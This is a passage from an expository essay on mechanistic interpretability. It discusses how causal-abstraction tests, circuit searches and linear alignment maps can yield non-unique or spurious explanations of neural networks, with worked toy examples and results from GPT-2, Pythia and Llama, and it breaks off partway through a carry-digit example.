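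Huang and colleagues also found that a high IIA doesn't guarantee good predictions. The two generally rose together, but once IIA was close to 100%, further increases made no difference to prediction. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but still predicted errors poorly in the altered tasks, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If two locations have similar IIA, they suggest preferring the one that predicts better. Geiger and colleagues need a criterion like this to separate revealing maps from contrived ones.

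But all the inner variables in the experiment came from linear maps, not contrived ones, and the competing methods used confidence or features chosen without regard to their causal role. The results are good evidence that variables found by intervention are useful. Whether a variable found with a very flexible map would predict worse remains untested, and in Sutter and colleagues' experiment with new names, the flexible map did perfectly well on the trained model. The method also needs the model's answer to predict whether that answer is wrong, so it can't predict the answer itself.

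### Where the triviality goes

On this view, a network can implement an algorithm as easily as before, and only the further claim that the algorithm explains what the network does can rule algorithms out. This is a reasonable way to deal with the problem if that claim rules out enough of them.

Requiring a map to work on new inputs isn't enough to exclude contrived maps, because the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem work for every possible input, and the map from M∗ to M works for all sixteen inputs. The requirement can exclude contrived maps only if we have to *find* the map from a limited number of cases and then test it on the rest. That is a sensible rule for researchers, but it makes the verdict depend partly on the search method, since a better one might find the contrived map from the same cases.

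Arrows would give us inputs that the circuits weren't built for, but neither diagram specifies what would happen with arrows, or after more training. To decide whether M explains M∗, we would need to know more about the device than its variables and how they depend on one another. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and say that we also need to understand how a system learns.

We can also tell the circuits apart without new inputs by breaking one part in each. If B₁ sticks at 0 in M, the output is wrong for the eight inputs in which the first pair matches, but if D₁ sticks at 0 in M∗, the output is never wrong. So M∗ would not implement M if we had to set a variable by changing one part and leaving the rest of the wiring alone.

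That rule, like the demand for separate neurons, would be too strict for trained networks. Setting one rotated coordinate also replaces the functions of many neurons at once, so a trained network that compares both pairs in its own rotated coordinates would fail it along with M∗.

Allowing only linear maps would exclude the map from M∗ to M, which is the result most people want. If we plot D₁ against D₂, the four possible settings are the corners of a square. B₂ is 1 at two opposite corners and 0 at the other two, so no straight line separates the 1s from the 0s, and the map isn't linear. A limit on complexity might not exclude the map, because it uses only one gate. Geiger and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic to requiring linear maps but expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task.

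*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* goes further and argues that choosing variables is a subjective step that comes before any causal inference. That seems too pessimistic for the circuits, because anyone who traces the wires from D₁ will find that they lead nowhere. The claim is more plausible for a language model, where the features that interest researchers are not labelled parts.

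For interpretability, Geiger and colleagues have replaced a test that every algorithm passes with a question that experiments can help to answer. This doesn't give functionalists what they need, because what counts as a good explanation depends on what someone wants to predict, and whether a rock has a mind can't depend on that.

### Two inputs that are always equal

The exception for a single, exactly specified behaviour can also be challenged. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a circuit with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An inner variable, X₃, copies X₁, and the output copies X₃. X₂ affects only another inner variable, which has no effect on the output. The inputs are always equal, so the circuit receives only (0, 0) or (1, 1).

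Another algorithm has three variables in a chain, where Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. We match Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with the output, but deliberately match Y₁ with the wrong input, X₂. The algorithm and the circuit agree on ordinary runs. They also agree when we intervene on the middle of the chain. On input (0, 0), setting either Y₂ or X₃ to 1 gives an output of 1. The algorithm therefore passes, although it represents the irrelevant input as the cause of the output.

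The conclusion changes if we can also set one input at a time. According to the algorithm, changing X₂ to 1 from a starting input of (0, 0) should change the output to 1, and the output stays at 0. But this test uses an input that we assumed never occurs.

One reader replied that the algorithm should include an explicit condition that the inputs are equal. The post's author answered that this would make the algorithm's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism. That seems right, because we can still ask which input the output came from even when the behaviour is exactly specified and every prediction is correct.

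Geiger and colleagues could reply that their definition lets us set each input separately, so it would reject the bad match. The post already addresses this objection by suggesting that we treat the pair of inputs as one variable. We then always set both inputs together, and the algorithm passes again.

Something similar could easily happen in a study of verb agreement. In "The keys are", the subject is also the noun nearest to the verb. If a researcher used only sentences like this, the descriptions "the subject sets the number state" and "the nearest noun sets the number state" would pass the same swap tests. A sentence beginning "The key next to the cabinets" distinguishes them because its subject and the noun nearest to the verb differ in number.

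Some properties can be separated by choosing suitable sentences, but others occur together in all the text a model ever processes. A researcher can separate those only by changing the activations directly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Some of these departures are harmless, but the researcher still has to show that the result reflects how the model normally works.

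## A small network with many valid circuits

Geiger and colleagues designed M and M∗ by hand to show that two algorithms can fit one system. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in trained networks. They borrowed identifiability from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the standards researchers set for explanations.

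Nobody can check this in a language model, because there are too many candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues therefore used networks with so few neurons that the researchers could list and test every candidate. The networks were multi-layer perceptrons, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a simple function to the result. The researchers trained them on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

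XOR also has only four possible inputs. If several explanations fit all four, we can't hope that more data will eliminate the extra ones.

### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies that researchers use to explain a network:

- **Where-then-what** starts by finding a circuit. The researcher deletes parts of the network and checks whether the rest still gives the right answers. If it does, the researcher interprets the circuit by deciding which activations of each neuron count as 0 and which as 1, and which logic gate the neuron then computes.
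- **What-then-where** starts with an algorithm, such as a formula for XOR. The researcher looks for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithm's inner variables, and tests each choice with interchange interventions.

Distributed alignment search is a what-then-where method that has to learn its map between an algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In a tiny network, we can instead test every group of neurons.

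Neither strategy gave a unique explanation. In a network trained on XOR, the where-then-what search found 85 circuits that got all four answers right. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. The what-then-where search found more than one algorithm that passed the intervention test, and a single algorithm could match several sets of neurons. This search found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of neurons, counting only those where no smaller set would work.

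*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in its summary of these results that the number of explanations grows dramatically with network size. Training one network on several functions at once also did not reliably narrow the explanations to one.

### Two readings of the same neurons

A circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because the researcher has several free choices to make for each neuron. We can see this in a network with two hidden neurons, P and Q, and inputs *x* and *y*:

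- P = 3 − 2*x* − 2*y*, or 0 if that is negative
- Q = 2*x* + 2*y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- The output is 1 if P + Q is less than 2.5, and 0 otherwise

This network computes XOR. To interpret it, we have to choose a cutoff above which an activation counts as 1. The table shows the results for a cutoff of 0.5 and a cutoff of 2:

| Inputs | P, Q | Output | P, Q with cutoff 0.5 | P, Q with cutoff 2 |
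|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

With the low cutoff, P is 1 when the inputs are not both 1, and Q is 1 when at least one of them is. The output is 1 when P and Q are both 1. With the high cutoff, P is 1 when neither input is 1, and Q is 1 when both are. The output is 1 when P and Q are both 0. Both readings give the right answer for every input. An appendix to Méloux and colleagues' paper contains a neuron with the same ambiguity, which computes "not both" or "neither" depending on the threshold.

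The gates can also be read in more than one way. With the low cutoff, P and Q are never both 0, so the table doesn't determine what the output gate would do in that case. It could check whether both are 1 or whether they are equal. When several neurons each allow several readings, the possibilities multiply, which is probably why a small circuit can have hundreds of interpretations.

An interchange intervention settles the choice of cutoff. With (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping only P changes P to 3 and leaves Q at 1, so their sum is 4 and the network outputs 0. With the low cutoff, "not both" is true of the source and "at least one" is true of the base, so the output should be 1. With the high cutoff, "neither" is true of the source, so the output should be 0, which matches the actual output.

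P and Q each take three values, so there are nine combinations, of which ordinary inputs produce three and swaps produce the other six. The high-cutoff reading is correct for all nine, while the low-cutoff reading is wrong for the six that require a swap. A where-then-what search can accept a reading without testing it with swaps, so the 45,000 interpretations don't show how much would remain undecided after interventions. The matches from the what-then-where search are stronger evidence of non-uniqueness because they had already passed such a test.

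### Many explanations but not any explanation

These results are quite different from Sutter and colleagues' theorem, under which *every* algorithm for a task fits a network if we allow any alignment map. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons, which is the strictest kind of map, and most algorithms did not fit. In one of their examples, only 4 of 56 candidate formulas for XOR fit the network.

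Learning that one of these four formulas fits is informative, because it distinguishes this network from any that fits only some of the other 52. But it doesn't show that the network uses this formula *instead of* the other three.

The distinction also matters in practice, because a method can do well on one problem and badly on the other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that researchers should check that a circuit is specific to its task as well as consistent across inputs, since a circuit that turns up for any task reveals little about how the model does a particular one. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and blocks of neurons, turned out to be consistent but not specific, because they were largely the same whatever the task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific but not consistent.

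Descriptions in terms of component circuits are close to trivially satisfied, since finding such a circuit barely distinguishes one task from another. Neuron circuits give a finer description, and we learn something about the task from them, but we find different circuits for different inputs, so the description is not unique. A level of detail between the two may avoid both problems, but this isn't guaranteed.

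### Harmless and conflicting cases

A count of explanations treats them all as rivals, but many of them are compatible.

The simplest harmless case is a change of labels. In our network, we read a high value of P as "neither input is 1". We could just as well exchange 0 and 1 and read a low value of P as "at least one input is 1". If we do the same with Q, a low value means "not both". The output is then 1 when both new variables are 1, so the formula has different gates. But it sorts the activations into the same groups and predicts the same output after every swap. Two of the four formulas that fit in Méloux and colleagues' example are related in this way, as they are mapped to the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged.

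Two descriptions can also differ harmlessly in how much detail they give. We could describe our network with a single inner variable, "neither input is 1", and work out the answer from that variable and the inputs in one step. This leaves out the variable for "both", but the two descriptions don't contradict each other, because everything the simpler one predicts about swapping P also follows from the fuller one.

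Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that we should not want to eliminate this kind of multiplicity. They study when two models share an interpretation. Every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and we get others by choosing different levels of abstraction, so they conclude that interpretations cannot be unique. They show that a useful notion of equivalence needs interpretations that depend on the level of abstraction. That seems right, because if we accepted only the most detailed description, two networks with different wiring could never count as doing the same thing.

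The two cutoffs give conflicting readings of the network. On one, Q supplies the information that at least one input is 1, and on the other, P does. The readings also predict different outputs when we swap P alone, so at most one can be right about how the network combines its neurons.

If two algorithms have their variables in the same locations but predict different outputs for some swap, they can't both pass every swap. Two conflicting algorithms that do both pass must therefore have their variables in different locations, or differ in ways the chosen swaps don't test. To sort a list of explanations, we can take each pair, look for an intervention on which their predictions differ, and carry it out. If there isn't one, the choice between them may still matter for understanding, but it won't affect our predictions about that network under those interventions.

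*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example, in which a standard test can't distinguish between the possible circuits but a better test can. A network has one input, X, and two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1. If we delete B by fixing it at 0, the output still equals X, so A alone is a faithful circuit. B alone is also faithful, and so are A and B together.

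The circuits with A alone and B alone are the same size, so we can't choose between them by picking the smallest, and each misses half of the mechanism. We can tell the circuits apart by intervening on single nodes. When X is 1 and we set A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is still 1, but the circuit with A alone would output 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network under every such intervention.

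In this network, requiring an explanation to be minimal excludes the only complete one, even though minimality is a natural requirement. Researchers often prefer small circuits, so they could easily make the same mistake in a larger network with a backup mechanism.

### Circuits in language models

One could reasonably object that networks with a handful of neurons may be unusual. Several papers published in 2026 looked for the same problem in language models and reached different conclusions about how serious it is.

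*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with different structures implemented the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the multiplicity was harmless. It also describes earlier work on models that write out their reasoning before answering. In such a model, several parallel pathways produce the same answer, each using a different part of the text, such as the question or the reasoning so far. These pathways are a large-scale version of A and B. It remains open whether circuits built from learned features, instead of the model's own components, are equally non-unique.

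*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a careful researcher could defend making either way when looking for a circuit. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so we can't treat them as different descriptions of one mechanism. This may be partly due to how researchers score circuits. The paper cites an earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of how parts of the network are deleted.

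These results are compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs, while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the analysis. Changing the analysis can change what counts as a good circuit, so it's not surprising that the circuits judged best do different things. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that even replacing examples with equivalent ones of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. We would need to test such circuits against each other to know whether the difference is harmless.

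*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the exhaustive search. It takes a group of neurons that a researcher would report as the cause of an answer and tests every subset of the group, in language models from three families. It often found alternatives when the model was unsure of its answer, and found them less often when the model was confident. This may be because an unsure model gives two answers nearly equal scores, so many small changes can switch the answer. If so, some of the alternatives are evidence of a close decision more than of rival mechanisms. But the search can't find alternatives outside the group, so the true number could be higher even for confident answers.

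### What a feature's name refers to

Suppose a researcher studies the network with two copies of X and writes about "the copy node", defined as the node that copies the input and passes it on to the output. A and B both fit this definition. They have the same connections, so no further experiment on their causal roles will show that one fits better than the other. Which node does "the copy node" refer to, if either?

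David Lewis gave two answers, at different times, to the question of what a theory's terms refer to when the theory has several realisers. In 1970, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he held that they refer to nothing. He argued mostly against the alternative he found in Carnap, whose account implies that the terms name the parts of one realiser or another, without settling which. We would then have to choose a realiser arbitrarily. Lewis thought this conceded too much to people who see a theory as only a device for calculating, and that it didn't fit our impression that we understand the terms of a true theory without making such a choice.

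Lewis qualified this answer by saying that he wanted to insist on a unique realiser unless that standard was too high to meet. If multiple realisation were inevitable, he said, we could not reasonably treat every theory with several realisers as a failure, but he saw no reason to think it was inevitable.

Méloux and colleagues' results raise a problem for that condition. If almost every explanation of even a tiny network has rivals, Lewis's strict rule would leave interpretability with many empty names. But researchers may still be able to meet the standard by adding further old terms to a description, as in the grammar example. For instance, we could ask for the node that copies the input *and* has a certain position in the layer. That would give us a unique referent, but only by specifying the node's location, and we would learn nothing more about what the node does.

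By 1994 Lewis had become more lenient. Lewis (1994), following Hartry Field, suggests in *Reduction of Mind* that when two states occupy a role, it may be better, at least sometimes, to say that the name is indeterminate in reference than to say that it names neither state. He compares the name to "the moon of Mars". Mars has two moons, so we could say that the phrase names neither of them or that its reference is indeterminate between them.

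This fits the copy node much better. We can treat a statement as true if it's true of both A and B, and as false if it's false of both. "The copy node is 1 when the input is 1" is then true, and so is "deleting the copy node alone leaves the output unchanged". "The copy node is A" is neither true nor false. The researcher can keep nearly everything in the original paper except the claim that the feature is a particular node, which Lewis's argument for identities needed.

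Calling a name indeterminate is less of a solution when the candidates play different roles. If we only observe ordinary runs of the network with P and Q, "the neuron that records whether at least one input is 1" could name P or Q, because we can recover that information from either. But replacing the neuron's value on input (0, 1) with its value on (0, 0) changes the output for P but not for Q. Calling the name indeterminate would hide this difference, so we should do the experiment first and accept indeterminacy only among candidates it can't distinguish.

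Vagueness in a definition is a separate and usually milder problem. Papineau (1996) argues that it's often imprecise which of a theory's assumptions define a term, but that this doesn't normally make the term's reference indeterminate. For instance, two researchers might disagree about whether "controls the verb in Spanish" is part of the definition of the number state and still pick out the same direction. Lewis's *Naming the Colours* (1997) likewise allows that something that fills a role imperfectly can deserve the name well enough. A direction with an IIA of 95% could therefore still be the number state, provided no other direction fills the role equally well.

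### Whether there has to be one explanation

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. They describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to let us predict or control the network's behaviour. If several explanations do this, we can use whichever is most convenient. Engineers do something similar when they describe the same electrical circuit in terms of either voltages or currents.

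The pragmatic view handles harmless multiplicity well. It also helps when explanations conflict, because conflicting explanations usually imply different results for some intervention. Someone who wants to control our network by changing P has a practical reason to reject the low cutoff, and doesn't need a theory of the one true explanation to do so.

The weakness of judging explanations by whether they help us predict and control a network is that the result depends on what we intend to do. Two explanations that fit every change we have tried can still differ about one we make next year. In the network with two copies, a researcher who deletes only B will find A a good explanation. This mistake would matter if someone disabled A to prevent an output of 1, because B would still produce it. Safety researchers who hope to remove a dangerous capability face much the same problem.

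Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation's uniqueness may be essential to a sense of understanding. Butterfield and Gomes, like Lewis, need uniqueness to deduce identities between the states in one theory and those in another.

Finding a unique explanation requires stricter criteria than current methods use. Méloux and colleagues discuss such criteria, as well as the inner interpretability framework, which requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables from data, has conditions under which those variables are identifiable. In the two-copies network, single-node interventions identified the full circuit, which shows that an extra criterion can work. The same network shows that a plausible criterion such as minimality can fail.

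I expect most researchers to settle for a description that is unique apart from harmless differences. Identity arguments require only this, if we don't count relabelled formulas as competing descriptions.

That standard is still demanding when an explanation has official consequences. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers explanations filed with a regulator rather than published in a journal. If seven defensible choices lead to circuits that do different things, a company could report the circuit that looks most reassuring and still defend each step of its analysis. A regulator could reasonably ask to see the circuits from the other choices too.

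## A carry digit in a direction the model seems not to use

Allowing only linear maps blocks Sutter and colleagues' construction, but a linear map can still give a misleading result in a simpler way. It can combine a direction that carries some information but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but doesn't carry that information. Copying the value along the combined direction from one run to another then has the expected effect, even though neither original direction does both.

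In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion and explain it with a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Three neurons that copy a number

The network takes in a number *x* and outputs the same number. It has three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = *x*, but the output ignores this neuron.
- h₂ = 0 for every input, but the output would add twice its value.
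- h₃ = *x*, and the output adds its value.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals *x*, and only h₃ carries *x* to the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected, because changing it has no effect, and h₂ dormant, because it could change the output but never varies.

Now take 1 as the base and 5 as the source. Copying h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Copying h₁ and h₂ together changes nothing. But suppose we copy only the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which gives them equal weight. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the swap has to add 4 to it. It does this by adding 2 to each neuron, which wakes up h₂:

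| What we copy from the source | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last swap gives the right output for any base and source, so its IIA is 100%. A researcher who tested only this direction would conclude that it carries the number from input to output. The warning sign is in the row above, where copying both neurons in full has no effect. In ordinary runs, h₁ and h₂ never change together, and the swap works only because it forces them to.

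### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the task with two names. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its output. The block of neurons in layer 8 sits between the heads that send the signal and most of those that receive it, but Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little.

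Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction in this block that carries the signal. The block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so there are at least 2,304 dimensions along which the neurons can change without changing the output. These dimensions make up the null space. To check the direction, the researchers split it into a part inside the null space, which can't affect anything later in the model, and a part outside it.

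They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, on a logarithmic scale. GPT-2 normally makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. A 100% reduction would make the two names equally probable, and a larger one would make the wrong name more probable.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the neuron block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
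| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole neuron block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The neuron block behaves like h₁ and h₂. One direction in it has a substantial effect, but the whole block has no effect of the expected sign, and most of the single direction's effect disappears when the part that nothing reads is removed. The residual stream shows none of these signs. The later heads together read all of it, so it has no strict null space, and the researchers instead removed the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read.

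Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such directions don't depend on training. They expect to find one in any block of neurons between a component that sends a signal and one that receives it, whether or not the block is involved in the task.

This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts even in layers that don't seem to store them. Changing the output weights of one neuron block can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, an edit of this kind is nearly equivalent to changing one direction in the block, and that the change depends almost entirely on the null space. The edit can therefore create a new route to "Rome" in a layer that had no part in producing "Paris". Such an edit is adequate for changing the answer,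 but it doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

### Whether it is an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), so the two groups overlap.

Their main argument is that using a null space isn't in itself unfaithful. A network's inputs make its activations vary in certain directions, and the next layer reads certain directions, but the two sets need not coincide. A direction that really carries a variable will therefore usually have a component that doesn't affect the next layer, and rejecting every such direction would mean rejecting good explanations.

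Wu and colleagues try to show this with h₃, the neuron that everyone agrees carries the number. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃. We can split the direction of h₃, which is (0, 0, 1) in the order h₁, h₂, h₃, into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part in the null space, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that swapping along the first part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while swapping h₃ raises it to 5. They argue that h₃ would therefore count as an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' test.

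The figure of 1.8 is misleading because (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than one unit, so using it in the swap formula moves the base only a fifth of the way to the source. Makelov and colleagues define the swap with a direction of length one. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction to read, and the part of the halfway direction that the output reads therefore points along (0, 2, 1) too. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, though not for the reason they give.

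Their other point about the network goes deeper. They compare it to calculating *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies *x* in two different ways. We can see this by replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference. Since 2h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), the output is

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = *x* − *x* + *x*

We can say that h₃ carries the number while the first two terms cancel or, equally, that h₁ + h₂ carries it while the other two cancel. On the second description, the swap that looked like an illusion changes the real variable. Makelov and colleagues accept this and say their labels for the three neurons are artificial.

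Makelov and colleagues think the labels are better justified in GPT-2. A similar change of description there would have to mix the neuron block with signals that bypass it, and much earlier work suggests that neuron blocks and attention heads do different jobs. This is the same kind of assumption as Chalmers's requirement of separate parts. They also think it unlikely that the block really contains two name signals that cancel exactly, because similar directions exist even with random weights and every idle block on the path would have to contain such a pair. That is a good argument against every block containing a pair, but it can't rule out a pair in a particular block. They admit that calling an explanation illusory presupposes some notion of the true one, and that they have no definition of it.

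The two groups also disagree about how much there is to explain in GPT-2. The direction in the neuron block switched only 4.2% of answers, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any structure. They add that the measure based on preference can exaggerate an effect. If a swap lowered the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference would fall by about 50%, but the model's answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components sending the same signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

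Both points are reasonable, but the low accuracy matters more for causal abstraction. A researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected this direction, so the result doesn't show that DAS gives high scores to spurious variables. Makelov and colleagues got much higher success rates when they made GPT-2 XL swap one landmark's city for another's, but they fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, the algorithm in that test just returns the source's answer, which hardly requires an inner variable.

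### A neuron that records gender

*Parasite Features* avoids these weaknesses. Its spurious features score highly on inputs not used in the search, and they don't need a null space. Denis Sutter worked on both this paper and the theorem about unrestricted maps, but this paper uses only linear maps.

The paper starts with an invented grammar rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. "The man next to the counter" would take "is", and "The woman next to the counter" would take "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, so we hope no causal test finds it.

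Suppose an ordinary model has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and we add one neuron to the same layer. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. No other part of the model uses its output, so the enlarged model behaves like the original on every input. A linear map can still pick out a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the activation along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman to a sentence about a man makes the verb plural.

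The added neuron is much like D₁ in circuit M∗, except that allowing only linear maps was enough to keep D₁ from being mistaken for a working variable.

Real models represent many properties of a text at once, including some that don't matter to the word they are about to predict, so there is no need to add a neuron. *Parasite Features* calls a direction discriminative if inputs with and without some property fall on opposite sides of it, and steering if moving far enough along it changes the output in a particular way. A parasite feature is an apparent variable that an alignment map creates by connecting a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction.

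Makelov and colleagues' illusion is then a special case of a parasite feature, in which the discriminative direction lies in the null space and the steering direction is dormant. With other parasite features, the model may use the discriminative direction for something else, and the steering direction may be active in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues' defence of null spaces therefore doesn't cover all parasite features.

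### When a linear map can make the connection

The paper's first theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can always connect the two directions. It concerns an algorithm with one inner variable, which is 1 for inputs with some property and 0 for the rest. We need five quantities:

- The steering threshold, *S*. Beyond *S* along the steering direction, the network gives the output that the algorithm gives for 1. Beyond −*S*, it gives the output for 0.
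- The discrimination threshold, *D*. Every input with the property lies beyond *D* along the discriminative direction, and every other input lies beyond −*D*.
- The largest steering activation, *m*, which is how far from zero any input lies along the steering direction.
- The gap, which is the smallest distance along that direction between any input and the nearer threshold.
- The spread, which is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs in the same class.

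If the two directions aren't parallel, such a map exists whenever

gap / spread > (*m* + *S*) / 2*D*

Suppose *S* is 1, *D* is 2 and *m* is 0.5. The gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The right-hand side is 1.5/4 = 0.375, so the spread must be less than 0.5/0.375, or about 1.33.

The reason for the condition is easiest to see when the directions are perpendicular. The map takes the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by some factor, and moves the base that far along the steering direction. If the inputs belong to different classes, they differ by more than 4. The base may have to move from −0.5 to beyond 1, a distance of more than 1.5, so the factor must be at least 0.375. If the inputs belong to the same class, the move must be too small to reach a threshold, so the factor times the spread must be less than 0.5. If the spread is 1, a factor of 0.4 meets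 both requirements, because it moves the base by more than 1.6 in a swap between classes and by at most 0.4 in a swap within a class.

This calculation does not depend on what the two directions represent. If a property divides the inputs into two tight, well-separated groups, a linear map can make that property control anything the layer has a suitable steering direction for.

The theorem also needs the network's output to agree with the algorithm before any swap, a condition the paper doesn't state. The proof relies on it because its argument is only that a swap within a class leaves the output unchanged. The condition fails in the gender example, where the algorithm requires "are" after "the woman" but the model predicts "is". Copying from one sentence about a woman to another leaves "is" in place. The paper's experiment avoids this problem by counting no change as correct when both subjects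 have the same gender. It therefore tests whether *changing* the gender changes the verb, which is less than the full invented rule. The problem doesn't arise in arithmetic, where the model already gets nearly all the answers right.

A second theorem covers pure rotations, which need stricter conditions. A rotation has to measure and move along the same direction, so it passes on only half of the difference, and this factor can't be increased. This is why h₂ needed a weight of 2 in the three-neuron network. In our numerical example, *D* would have to exceed *m* + *S* = 1.5, which it does. The spreads within a class along the two directions would also have to add up to less than twice the gap, which is 1. Restricting researchers to rotations therefore makes parasites rarer but doesn't rule them out.

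### Gender and verbs in Pythia

To look for parasites in real models, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole layer, then stretches only the plane formed by the first two coordinates. In the version they trained, the stretching adds three adjustable numbers. A swap copies the first of the two coordinates. Because of the stretching, the direction the map measures can differ from the direction in which it moves the activations.

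They trained these maps on Pythia-1B with 400 pairs of sentences for the invented rule of grammar, and tested them on 50 new pairs. In many layers, copying the coordinate from a sentence whose subject had the other gender made the model favour the other verb form. The effect was strongest in layer 4. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The results in other models varied. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation raised the odds of the intended verb form about eightfold, and the best map with stretching raised them about seventeenfold. In GPT-2 Medium, allowing only rotations made little difference, since the best rotation raised the odds about thirteenfold and the best map with stretching about twelvefold. For comparison, a map with stretching for *real* number agreement in Pythia raised the odds about 74-fold.

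The researchers also made a sentence's topic control the model's answer about its sentiment. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The trained map assigned "positive" to entertainment and "negative" to food. Copying its coordinate from the sentence about breakfast to the same sentence about a concert made "negative" more likely, although both sentences are complimentary. On nouns and adjectives not used in the search, swaps between the topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other one by about 37. Testing on new words exposed the maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to an untrained model, but it doesn't expose this one, because a trained model represents food and entertainment consistently.

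None of this would mislead anyone, because nobody believes that English verbs agree with gender or that food is bad news. A parasite is a risk when it appears where a researcher expects a real variable.

### Carrying the one

When we add two-digit numbers by hand, we add the ones digits and carry a one to the tens if the total is more than 9. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models do the same, with a variable that records whether there is a carry. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but searches with rotations had failed to find this variable.

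If the carry variable exists, swapping it should change the answer by 10. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, because 7 + 4 = 11, and the sum 18 + 11 = 29 has none. Copying the absence of a carry from the second sum to the first should turn 91 into 81. *Parasite Features* reports that this swap works with the stretched map, best in layer 20, on 1,000 test pairs kept out of the search. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the rotations had been too simple and that a little extra flexibility had revealed the carry digit.

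To see what the map was doing, the researchers moved sums to points across the plane it had found, choosing a sum at random for each point, and recorded how the answer changed. They call the result an intervention landscape. Ordinary sums with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal, but both groups were in a region where the answer did not change. The answer went up or down by 10 only towards the two ends of the other diagonal.

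A simplified version of the plane shows how a swap can still succeed. Put sums without a carry at (−1, 1) and sums with a carry at (1, −1). The swap copies only the first coordinate:

| Base | Source | Base after the swap | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
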